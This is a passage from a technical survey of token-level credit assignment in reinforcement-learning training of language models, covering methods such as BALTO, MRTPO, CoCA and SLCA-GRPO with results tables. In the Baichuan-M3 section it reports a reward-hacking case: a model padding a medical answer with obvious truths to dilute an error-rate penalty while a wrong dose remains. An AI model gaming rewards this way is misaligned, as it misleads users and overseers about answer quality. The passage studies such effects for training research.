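If the first sentence gets +1 and the second gets −1, the update is $s_1 - s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of $v_t$ over the two sentences. When $s_1$ and $s_2$ are perpendicular, a small step makes the date more likely and the wrong port less likely.

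The two sentences still share all the model's parameters, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ may overlap. Suppose $s_1$ has length 1, $s_2$ has length 3, and their inner product is 1.5. The update then changes the log-probability of the first sentence by $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ per unit of step size, so the useful sentence becomes less likely too. This is a conflict over shared parameters, as in a multi-task trunk, and gradient manipulation can help with it. At the same step size, PCGrad's update would raise the first sentence's log-probability by 0.75 and still lower the second's by 6.75.

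Later tokens also depend on earlier ones. If the answer had opened with "Here are two facts about the voyage from Liverpool", a penalty on a later sentence alone would leave the opening in place, and the model would probably repeat the mistake. Reinforcement learning usually addresses this by also crediting each token with the scores that arrive after it, minus the future reward predicted by a network called a value model.

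This remedy mixes the scores again. In the Titanic example, the tokens of the first sentence would receive both the +1 and the −1. The errors average out over many samples, since the same first sentence will sometimes precede a true second sentence, but each sample gives a noisier training signal.

### Marks from annotators

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, introduced a method they call Fine-Grained RLHF. Their main task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in answers by a small model, T5-large. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given clause or sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models on different units of text:

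| Reward model | Unit it scores | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (also repetition and incoherence) | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 |

Each score enters PPO at the last token of the unit it covers. Apart from the usual KL penalty, the reward at token $t$ is

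$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j)$$

Here $T_j^k$ is the last token of unit $j$ for reward model $k$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a false sentence has two clauses, the first relevant and the second irrelevant. The last token of the first clause then gets +0.3, and the last token of the sentence gets $-0.3 - 0.5 = -0.8$. PPO computes each token's advantage from the rewards at that token and after it, so part of the −0.8 also counts toward the advantages of the tokens in the first clause.

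Marking errors took annotators about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers for ordinary RLHF. It also gave a more reliable signal. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a reward model trained on overall preferences.

Human reviewers then compared the method with ordinary RLHF on 200 questions. They found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and they marked fewer factual errors and irrelevant passages in them. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and those of ordinary RLHF in 24.5%, a difference of 12 questions that could be due to chance.

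This comparison changes both the number of criteria and the location of the scores. A second experiment used only one criterion, toxicity, which a widely used classifier scored from 0 to 1. In one version, GPT-2 received a single reward at the end of the text. In the other, each sentence's reward was the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. These differences add up to the starting score minus the final score, so the total reward is the same in both versions apart from a constant, and only its placement differs.

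For each prompt, Wu and colleagues recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic of four outputs. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 after training with one reward per sentence. Sentence-level rewards also kept the text more fluent. The placement of rewards mattered even though the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

### Relevance against completeness

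Separating the scores did not end the conflict between the criteria in the question-answering task. Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time and scored the resulting answers with all three:

| Trained with | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
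| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, which made its answers very complete. Removing the factuality reward instead led the model to answer directly and ignore the passages, so its answers were relevant but often invented. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer by about a third and lowered both completeness and factuality.

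A sentence of background information can make an answer more complete but less relevant. The relevance model marks the sentence as an error, while including it increases the completeness score, which covers the whole answer. The two objectives therefore conflict over the same tokens, and knowing where those tokens are doesn't determine whether the sentence should stay.

Completeness is also hard to score locally, because a missing fact has no tokens to mark.

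### Marks from fact-checking

A language model can mark errors itself if it has a reference text to check against. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured how concentrated such errors are when Qwen3-8B answers financial questions from supplied documents. On average, only 2.77% of a response's tokens were hallucinated, meaning the documents contradicted or did not support them. But 94.7% of groups of eight responses contained at least one with an error. A penalty on whole responses would therefore apply often and fall mainly on error-free text.

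BALTO assigns credit in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from a response, such as names, dates and figures.
2. It checks each claim against the reference documents.
3. Within each false claim, it finds the smallest set of tokens responsible. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it marks only "11.4%".
4. Each false token gets an advantage of −1, each token in a supported claim gets $N^-/N^+$, and every other token gets 0.

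$N^-$ and $N^+$ are the numbers of false and supported tokens. If a response has 3 false tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets an advantage of 0.05, and the advantages over the whole response add up to zero.

This balance removes any update that all the factual tokens share. Each token's direction can be written as $v_t = m + d_t$, where $m$ is the common part, perhaps a general tendency to state more facts. When the advantages sum to zero, $m$ cancels. With a fixed +1 for each supported token, the same response would leave $57m$, so the model would learn mainly to state more facts.

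A response with no false tokens gets no credit, because the model could otherwise raise its score by adding safe claims. Li and colleagues' formula can give advantages above 1, although they state that advantages always lie between −1 and 1. For example, with ten false tokens and two supported ones, each supported token would get an advantage of +5.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions and on RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with reference documents. Faithfulness is the percentage of responses without a false claim. Informativeness measures how well responses preserve the information in the untrained model's answers.

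| Method | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | Finance, faithful | Finance, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| GRPO, reward for having no errors | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| GRPO, reward for the share of correct claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO, whole-response advantage adjusted by token | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

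BALTO had the highest faithfulness on all three datasets and both model sizes that Li and colleagues tested. On the financial questions, it beat the better GRPO version by less than a point in faithfulness, but its answers kept more information.

All the methods lost information, which is unsurprising for BALTO, since its credit rewards only honesty. Li and colleagues also multiply the two measures into one score, on which BALTO beat every other training method. But BALTO training lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's combined score on the financial questions from 57.1 to 37.3.

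Further runs with Qwen3-8B on the financial questions tested the individual parts of the design:

| Change to BALTO | Faithful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| No credit for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Fixed +1 for supported tokens | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |
| 20% of false tokens left unmarked | 87.5 | 55.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked as false | 76.5 | 43.4 |

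With a fixed +1, the model gave more information and made far more errors, as would be expected from the uncancelled $57m$. Penalizing the whole claim instead of only the wrong figure also did considerable harm.

Li and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that wrongly marking a correct token is worse than missing a false one. The test is uneven, though, because supported tokens probably far outnumber false ones, so wrongly marking 20% of them makes many more mistakes. Wrong marks are still a practical problem, since people who checked 90 samples found that about 19% of the claims the checker had called false were correct.

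### Diluting the error rate

Finding the false claims helps less if the training method then reduces them to one number for the whole response. A common choice is to subtract the error rate from the task reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\, \frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $N_{\text{false}}$ and $N_{\text{total}}$ count claims. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical language model, describe how a model can exploit this penalty. Suppose an answer makes five claims, one of which is a wrong dose, so its error rate is 20%. If the model adds fifteen obvious truths, such as that a fever is a raised body temperature, the error rate falls to 5%. The patient still reads the wrong dose, and training now reinforces the padding.

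The GRPO baseline that rewards the share of correct claims has the same weakness. BALTO limits this weakness because padding does not increase a response's total positive credit. However, padding next to an error still receives part of that credit.

Dou and colleagues also warn of the opposite reaction, in which the model avoids the penalty by writing short, cautious answers. Their remedy has three parts. It merges claims with nearly the same meaning, weights the remaining ones by importance, and applies the penalty fully only when the answer is otherwise good:

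$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\, \frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $b_k$ is 1 if the checker refuted claim $k$ or could not confirm it, and 0 otherwise. The factor $\lambda$ rises from almost 0 at a task reward of 0.75 to almost 1 at 0.95. The weight $w_k$ measures how close the claim's meaning is to that of the nearest sentence in the response.

Merging should stop a model from padding its answer with rewordings of one fact, but the weights may not stop it from padding with different facts. An obvious fact stated in its own short sentence matches that sentence almost exactly, so the formula gives it a high weight.

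In the full 235-billion-parameter model, this training reduced refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and unconfirmed ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, the plain error-rate penalty reduced false claims about as much but severely damaged medical performance. Dou and colleagues attribute this damage to excessive caution, so the comparison supports the gradual penalty more than the defence against padding.

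For consultations, in which the model questions a simulated patient over many turns, they scored individual exchanges. A checker flags an exchange that, for instance, repeats an earlier question, and the method reduces the reward for that exchange alone:

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R$ is the reward for the whole consultation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation before any penalties. The factor $\gamma_j$ is 1 for a clean exchange and about 0.1 for a repeated question. If $R$ is 0.8, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, clean exchanges get +2 and a repeated question gets −5.2.

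Training only on the reward for the whole consultation made the model repeat itself more. A repetition penalty on the whole consultation fixed this, but the questioning became much less logical. Penalising only the flagged exchanges reduced repetition and kept the questioning logical.

### Marks from the format

Sometimes the format of a response already separates its parts. An AI agent may write tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, and then an answer for the user. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether an opened product can be refunded to the original payment method. The agent correctly looks up the order and the refund policy, which allows only store credit for opened items, but then tells the customer that it can. A single low score for the whole response would discourage the correct lookups along with the wrong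 answer.

SLCA-GRPO treats the last stretch of text the model writes as the answer and everything before it as tool use. Like GDPO, it normalises the two rewards separately within each group of sampled responses, but it applies each reward only to the tokens in the part that reward scores.

The tool reward compares the agent's calls with a reference on their format, the tools chosen, the arguments, and the number of calls made at the first step. A language model judges the answer. The method still uses one policy and needs no extra samples.

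With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, success on held-out tasks from the training collection rose from 76.6% with ordinary GRPO to 79.1%. Success there means a tool score of at least 0.9, which closely follows the training reward, so two outside benchmarks are better evidence. Accuracy on BFCL, a test of single tool calls, rose from 68.4% to 69.8%. On τ²-Bench, where agents handle requests from airline, retail and telecom customers, success rose from 31.9% to 41.0%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points on τ²-Bench, and an 8-billion-parameter model gained 10.0 points.

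SLCA-GRPO changes both the normalisation and the destination of each reward. Zhan and colleagues separated the two changes on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Normalisation | Reward for tool tokens | Reward for answer tokens | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined (GRPO) | Both | Both | 31.9% |
| Separate | Both | Both | 37.4% |
| Separate | Both | Answer only | 34.0% |
| Separate | Tool only | Both | 41.4% |
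| Separate (SLCA-GRPO) | Tool only | Answer only | 41.0% |

Normalising the two rewards separately accounts for 5.5 points of the 9.1-point gain, even when every token receives both rewards. Most of the remaining gain comes from not applying the answer reward to the tool tokens. Applying the tool reward to the answer tokens did no harm. These figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of one to three points.

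Tuning the weights of the two rewards was a partial substitute. Of the four ratios tested, ordinary GRPO scored highest on τ²-Bench, at 35.2%, when tool use had three times the weight of the other reward.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the gradients from the tool tokens and the answer tokens stayed between −0.03 and 0.08. These gradients were almost perpendicular, like those from the sentences in the simplest version of the Titanic example, so PCGrad would have had little to correct. Ordinary GRPO did worse because it multiplied the tool tokens' gradient by an advantage that also depended on the answer.

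*Zoom-Zero* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to questions about videos. The model gives an answer and the time span that supports it, with the span between special tags. In a made-up group of five responses, one has the right answer but a time span that misses the evidence completely. Its combined advantage is +0.06, so GRPO would slightly reinforce the useless span. Another has the best span but the wrong answer, and its combined advantage is −0.58. Scored on their spans alone, the two responses would have advantages of −1.40 and +1.55.

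When the time-span tokens received credit for the span and the other tokens for the answer, average overlap with the correct span rose from 35.3% to 36.9% on one dataset and from 39.2% to 41.5% on another. Answer accuracy also rose slightly. This comparison, too, tests separate normalisation and separate placement together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

A response's format can't show where something was left out. If the agent answers without making a required tool call, there are no tool tokens to penalise, so SLCA-GRPO penalises the answer instead. When Zhan and colleagues removed both this penalty and the answer reward, the agent skipped required calls 14.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% under the full method.

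Strict separation also means that a lookup gets no credit for leading to a good answer, so only the tool reward can reinforce good lookups. Comparing calls with a single reference can undervalue other valid sequences. When Zhan and colleagues replaced this comparison with a judge that marked each task as solved or unsolved, SLCA-GRPO still beat GRPO on τ²-Bench (30.2% versus 25.5%). However, the method needs a clear boundary between tool use and answer, which a response that mixes code with explanation may lack.

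## Inferring which tokens each criterion concerns

Most scores don't identify the tokens they concern. For example, a program that runs a database query reports only whether the result was right, and a judge with a marking scheme marks each item only as met or not met. Several recent methods estimate those tokens from the score for the whole response. They don't need marked errors or a fixed format, but their estimates can be wrong.

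### Replaying a response without one criterion

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the information that each checker uses. One of its tasks is writing SQL database queries, with separate rewards for using the right format, running without an error, and returning the right result. The checkers for these rewards use, respectively, the format instructions, the database's error message and a correct reference query.

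Their method, MRTPO, measures how much each piece of information changes the model's predictions:

1. Standardise each reward separately within the group, as GDPO does, to get its advantage $A_k$.
2. Feed the finished response back through the model with all the information added to the prompt, and again with the information for reward $k$ left out. The model writes nothing new and only gives its probabilities for each next token.
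3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ at each token $t$:

$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_t^{\setminus k}\big) / \ln 2}$$

4. Convert these relevance scores into weights, and add up the weighted advantages at each token:

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}, \qquad A_t = \sum_k A_k\, w_{k,t}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The score $q_{k,t}$ is 0 if leaving out the information changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. Its average over the response is $\bar q_k$, so the weights average to 1 and each reward keeps the total credit it had under GDPO. Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which spreads half of each advantage evenly across tokens and the other half by relevance.

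In one training response, the model queried a table called "telefone", which did not exist. Leaving out the error message changed the predictions mostly at that word, so "telefone" received most of the penalty for a query that doesn't run.

The effect is clearest when two rewards disagree. Suppose a ten-token query has the right format (advantage +1) but the wrong result (−1). GDPO applies both advantages to every token, so they cancel. Now suppose the two format tags are three times as relevant to the format reward as the average token, the wrong column name is 5.5 times as relevant to the result reward, and for each reward all other tokens are half as relevant as average.

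| Tokens | Weight, format | Weight, result | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two format tags | 2.00 | 0.75 | +1.25 |
| Wrong column name | 0.75 | 3.25 | −2.50 |
| Seven others | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The advantages still add up to zero, but the update now encourages the tags and discourages the wrong column.

A safeguard in MRTPO weakens this effect. It caps the root mean square of the redistributed part of the advantages over each batch at that of the evenly spread part. If two rewards cancelled on every response in a batch, the evenly spread part would be zero, so the cap would reduce the redistributed part to zero as well and leave no update. Real batches also contain responses on which the rewards agree, but the cap gets tighter as conflict becomes more common, which is when redistribution would help most.

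### Gains over GDPO

Zhai and colleagues trained six Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two for each of three tasks. The table shows how many percentage points MRTPO gained over GDPO.

| Test | Rewards per response | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, average of six benchmarks | 3 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Instruction following, IFBench | 5–13 | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| Instruction following, average of all tests | 5–13 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
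| Tool calling, BFCL "Live" | 2 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Tool calling, BFCL "Non-Live" | 2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

IFBench tests kinds of checkable instructions that were not in the training data. Zhai and colleagues conclude from its results that the gain grows with the number of rewards. This is plausible because under GDPO each token receives the sum of all the advantages, and with more rewards, a larger part of that sum is unrelated to the token.

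The evidence is weak, however. Averaged over all the instruction-following tests, the gains were smaller than on text-to-SQL, which has only three rewards. On another of these tests, MulDimIF, the smaller model gained 2.5 points and the larger one lost 1.8. The tasks also differed in models, data and training length. Varying the number of constraints within one task would be a better test.

MRTPO had a larger effect on learning speed. After ten steps of training on tool calls, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO. The format reward depends on only a few tags, which get little of the credit when it is spread evenly across all tokens. The extra passes through the model made each training step 10–20% slower.

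On text-to-SQL, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with MRTPO. Two variants of MRTPO help explain the gain. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response reduced accuracy to 71.0%, so the gain depends on which tokens get which weights. Replaying all the rewards together, which gives them one shared set of weights, resulted in 72.6%. More than half of the gain therefore came from locating the important tokens, and the rest came from giving each reward its own set of weights.

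### Training a model to predict relevance

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a second language model, called a discriminator. Given a constraint and a response, the discriminator assigns each token a probability $p_t$ of being relevant to that constraint.

The training data consists of 62,714 responses that a stronger language model labelled. Some of them break a constraint on purpose, because another model rewrote a good response with as few changes as possible or answered without seeing the constraint. The labels follow fixed rules:

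| Constraint | Response satisfies it | Response violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to the whole text, such as tone or word count | Every token relevant | Every token relevant |
| Requires something, such as a given phrase | The phrase is relevant | No token relevant |
| Forbids something, such as a given word | No token relevant | The forbidden word is relevant |

During reinforcement learning, each token's reward for a constraint is $+p_t$ if the response satisfies the constraint and $-p_t$ otherwise. The method standardises these rewards within the response, averages the results over all constraints, and adds half of this average to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response.

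Suppose a ten-token response contains one forbidden word, and the discriminator gives that word a probability of 1 and the other tokens 0. The rewards are −1 for the word and 0 for the rest, with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Standardising them gives −3 for the forbidden word and +0.33 for every other token.

Standardising within one response keeps long responses from dominating the statistics, as they do when a method pools the tokens of a whole group. But it also drops the comparison with other responses. If all eight responses in a group contain a required phrase, the phrase still gets positive credit in each, whereas MRTPO's advantage for that constraint would be zero.

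The experiments used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Across four instruction-following benchmarks, the share of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint rose by an average of 1.8 points when the response-level reward was all-or-nothing. It rose by 3.2 points when that reward was the share of constraints satisfied, partly because one baseline run became unstable. The discriminator added 8.5% overhead to training.

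Accuracy depended on the quality of the labels. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy on IFEval was 70.4% with random token weights, 83.0% with even weights, and 85.2% with the full method. A discriminator trained on labels from a simpler prompt, without the rules in the table, did better than even weights on IFEval but worse on IFBench.

### Criteria that need a judge

Programs checked every constraint in MRTPO's instruction-following training, and many of those in *Rubrics to Tokens*. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, apply replay to medical and scientific questions, where a language model judges each response against a marking scheme. Their method first splits the response's advantage exactly into one credit per criterion:

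$$A_j = \frac{s_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j)}{\sum_{\ell:\, s_\ell > 0} s_\ell}$$

Here $s_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise, and $\bar z_j$ is the share of responses in the group that meet it. If a criterion is worth 5 of 20 points and only a quarter of the group meets it, a response that meets it gets a credit of +0.19.

CoCA then compares the model's predictions with and without that criterion in the prompt, and concentrates the credit on the tokens where the predictions differ most. To save computation, it does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits, and spreads the credit for the other criteria evenly across tokens.

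In about half of the sampled responses, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the total. Conflicts between a criterion and the total are therefore common, although a marking scheme with many criteria will contain some, even if they are minor.

With Qwen3-8B, the average score over seven benchmarks was 55.3% before training, 60.3% after ordinary training on the marking schemes and 64.5% after training with CoCA. Scores also rose on two multiple-choice tests, MedQA (73.8% to 77.6%) and GPQA-Diamond (51.6% to 54.4%), so the gains do not come only from learning to produce answers the judge rates highly. Shuffling the token weights reduced the average to 53.1%, below that of the untrained model. Shuffling did much less harm to MRTPO, probably in part because MRTPO spreads half of each advantage evenly.

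An earlier method, *CoRT*, replays the response with the whole marking scheme removed and redistributes only the total advantage. Every token keeps the sign of the total, so if the total is positive, training reinforces even the worst sentence in the response. The paper reports an average gain of 4.4 points over GRPO. However, CoRT did slightly worse than GRPO in Zhai and colleagues' tests, and beat ordinary training by only 0.4 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

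Replay can also determine whether a token gains or loses credit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Experience Twice*, raise a token's advantage if written criteria make the token more likely and lower it if they make the token less likely. They add this small correction to the usual advantage, and it improved agents' success at household and shopping tasks.

Other results suggest caution about using these signs. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only to match the predictions it makes when shown the marking scheme, its average score fell from 55.3% to 50.4%. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate, for each token in a reasoning step, how a reward model's score for the step would change if a blank replaced that token. Using only the size of this change gave 53.8% on mathematics tests, and using its sign as well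 gave 52.6%. They describe the estimates as noisy.

### Checking an attribution

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, defines credit by an experiment. In simplified form, the experimenter replaces a token $a$ with an alternative $a'$, lets the model continue from each, and compares the average rewards:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a'], \qquad \text{with the same text before both}$$

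Zhang treats judges, reward models and probability ratios as proxies until someone has calibrated them against a comparison of this kind. The result of the comparison also depends on the alternative chosen, since a wrong date may look harmless when compared with another wrong date but harmful when compared with the right one.

Testing every token like this would take far too many continuations, though a developer could test a sample. MRTPO's evidence is less direct. Zhai and colleagues used constraints whose checkers read a known part of the response and measured how much of the relevance fell on that part. The table shows results for 192 responses from Qwen2.5-7B.

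| Constraint | Share of relevance on the part checked | That part's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Include a keyword | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Use bullet points | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| All satisfied constraints | 27.6% | 10.1% |
| All violated constraints | 17.7% | 9.5% |

Replay clearly does better than chance, but it is imprecise. MRTPO distributes only half of each advantage by relevance, so about 19% of the credit for a satisfied constraint goes to the part that the checker reads, compared with 10% under GDPO. Some of the remaining credit may still be useful, because earlier tokens can lead up to the required phrase.

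*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses a simpler test. It takes pairs of texts that differ in a detail related to a fact about the user, such as a preference for mornings, and compares a model's predictions on them with and without that fact in the prompt. Adding the fact changed the predictions most at the tokens where the texts differed.

Results in mathematics are less encouraging. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) replayed 400 solutions with either a correct or an incorrect reference solution in the prompt. In both cases, the largest changes in probability were often on words such as "The", "So" and "But", while the probabilities of digits and operators barely changed. The probability of "The" rose sharply 17,515 times with a correct reference and 17,275 times with an incorrect one.

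These changes seem to reflect alternative phrasings of a solution more than errors in it. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* therefore gives less credit to the most sensitive tokens, the opposite of MRTPO's rule, and still improves on GRPO. The two findings are compatible if sensitivity means different things in different tasks. An instruction to end with a certain phrase concerns only the end of the response, whereas a reference solution can change the wording anywhere.

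Let $\Delta_j$ be the average relevance score of the tokens that matter to criterion $j$ minus that of the others, and let $b_j$ be the range of the scores. Zhu and colleagues prove that CoCA puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than an even split does if $\Delta_j$ is positive and the concentration setting $\beta$ is below $8\Delta_j / b_j^2$. For example, with a difference of 0.1 and a range of 0.5, the limit is 3.2. They set $\beta$ to 3 for science and 5 for medicine. Their analysis of whether the relevant tokens do score higher relies on word-level annotations by GPT-6 Astra, so it compares one model's judgement with another's.

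Replay also has a small measurement error. Feeding a text back through a model does not exactly reproduce the model's original internal state, because the order of rounding operations changes (*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, 2026).

### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

Zhai and colleagues cite helpful and harmless assistants as motivation but did not train on those criteria. Their closest test is AdvancedIF, which has human-written marking schemes. MRTPO beat GDPO on it by only 0.5 points with one model and less than 0.1 with the other. CoCA's medical criteria are closer to alignment, since one concerns when a patient should seek medical attention.

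Two papers have tested token-level attribution of harm. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trains a monitor to predict how harmful each token is, then uses its predictions in a version of DPO that penalises the most harmful tokens of rejected responses. A GPT-4.1 judge rated the resulting model more harmless than one trained with ordinary DPO and about as helpful. The helpfulness scores came from a separate set of ordinary prompts, so the comparison does not show what happens when both criteria apply to one response.

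*Robust Critics* (2026) found that splitting a harm detector's reward among tokens according to their contribution worked better than splitting it evenly or favouring later tokens, on both harmless and adversarial prompts. This test, too, involved attributing only one reward to tokens.

Human preferences for one response over another are harder to trace to particular tokens, because they often combine several criteria. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) learns to divide a preference-based reward first among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence. The shares within a sentence cannot be negative, so the method cannot reward one part of a sentence and penalise another.

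For honesty, the main evidence is still BALTO's, where reference documents show which claims are false.

### Criteria with no clear location

Relevant tokens are harder to identify when a response fails a criterion by omitting something, such as a warning to a patient not to take both Tylenol and acetaminophen. *Rubrics to Tokens* labels no token as relevant in such a case, so only the response-level advantage penalises the omission. Replaying the response with a reminder of the criterion can do better, because the reminder makes the missing text more likely where it belongs. For instance, when a response lacked required quotation marks, MRTPO found relevance at its opening token. But penalising that token only makes it less likely, and the lost probability goes to all the alternatives, mostly those that were already likely. A warning that could appear anywhere in the response also has no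 single place to penalise.

When a criterion concerns the whole text, as when an answer is condescending throughout, an even penalty is reasonable. *Rubrics to Tokens* marks every token in such an answer as relevant to tone, and standardising then cancels the token-level part, leaving the response-level advantage. The cancellation is exact only if all the relevance scores are equal. If half the tokens score 0.98 and the other half 0.99, the formula turns this difference into values of −1 and +1. Length also concerns the whole text, so MRTPO has to spread the length reward evenly. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) redistributes positive credit among tokens but applies every penalty evenly, so that every part of a bad response is penalised.

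**Details that are harmless alone can be harmful together.** Suppose an answer about an anonymous witness says that she is a dentist and names her village, which has only one dentist. Removing either detail makes the answer safe, so a method that removes one detail at a time attributes all of the harm to each. Adding either detail to an answer that has neither does no harm, so a method that adds one at a time attributes no harm to either. Averaging each detail's effect over both orders would attribute half the harm to each. For training, it makes sense to penalise whichever detail comes second, because a token's probability depends on the text before it. The model can then learn not to name the village after mentioning the profession, but still mention either one alone.

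**Two criteria can conflict over one token.** A model's first word, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", often determines whether it refuses. On a borderline question, a harmlessness reward may favour "Sorry" while a helpfulness reward penalises it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for the tokens that matter most to safety by comparing a safety-trained model's probabilities with those of its base model on harmful questions.

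Suppose the advantage is +1 for harmlessness and −1 for the other criterion, and both rewards give the first word a weight of 4. The two advantages cancel at that word, just as they would without attribution. If the harmlessness weight is 2 instead, the combined advantage is −2 and training discourages the refusal, although the developer weighted the two criteria equally. The other tokens get slightly positive credit in return, but this has little effect because they were already likely once the response began with "Sorry". An error in estimating relevance can therefore act like a change in the developer's weights.

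Even with perfect attribution, satisfying both criteria would take a different response, such as a safe partial answer.
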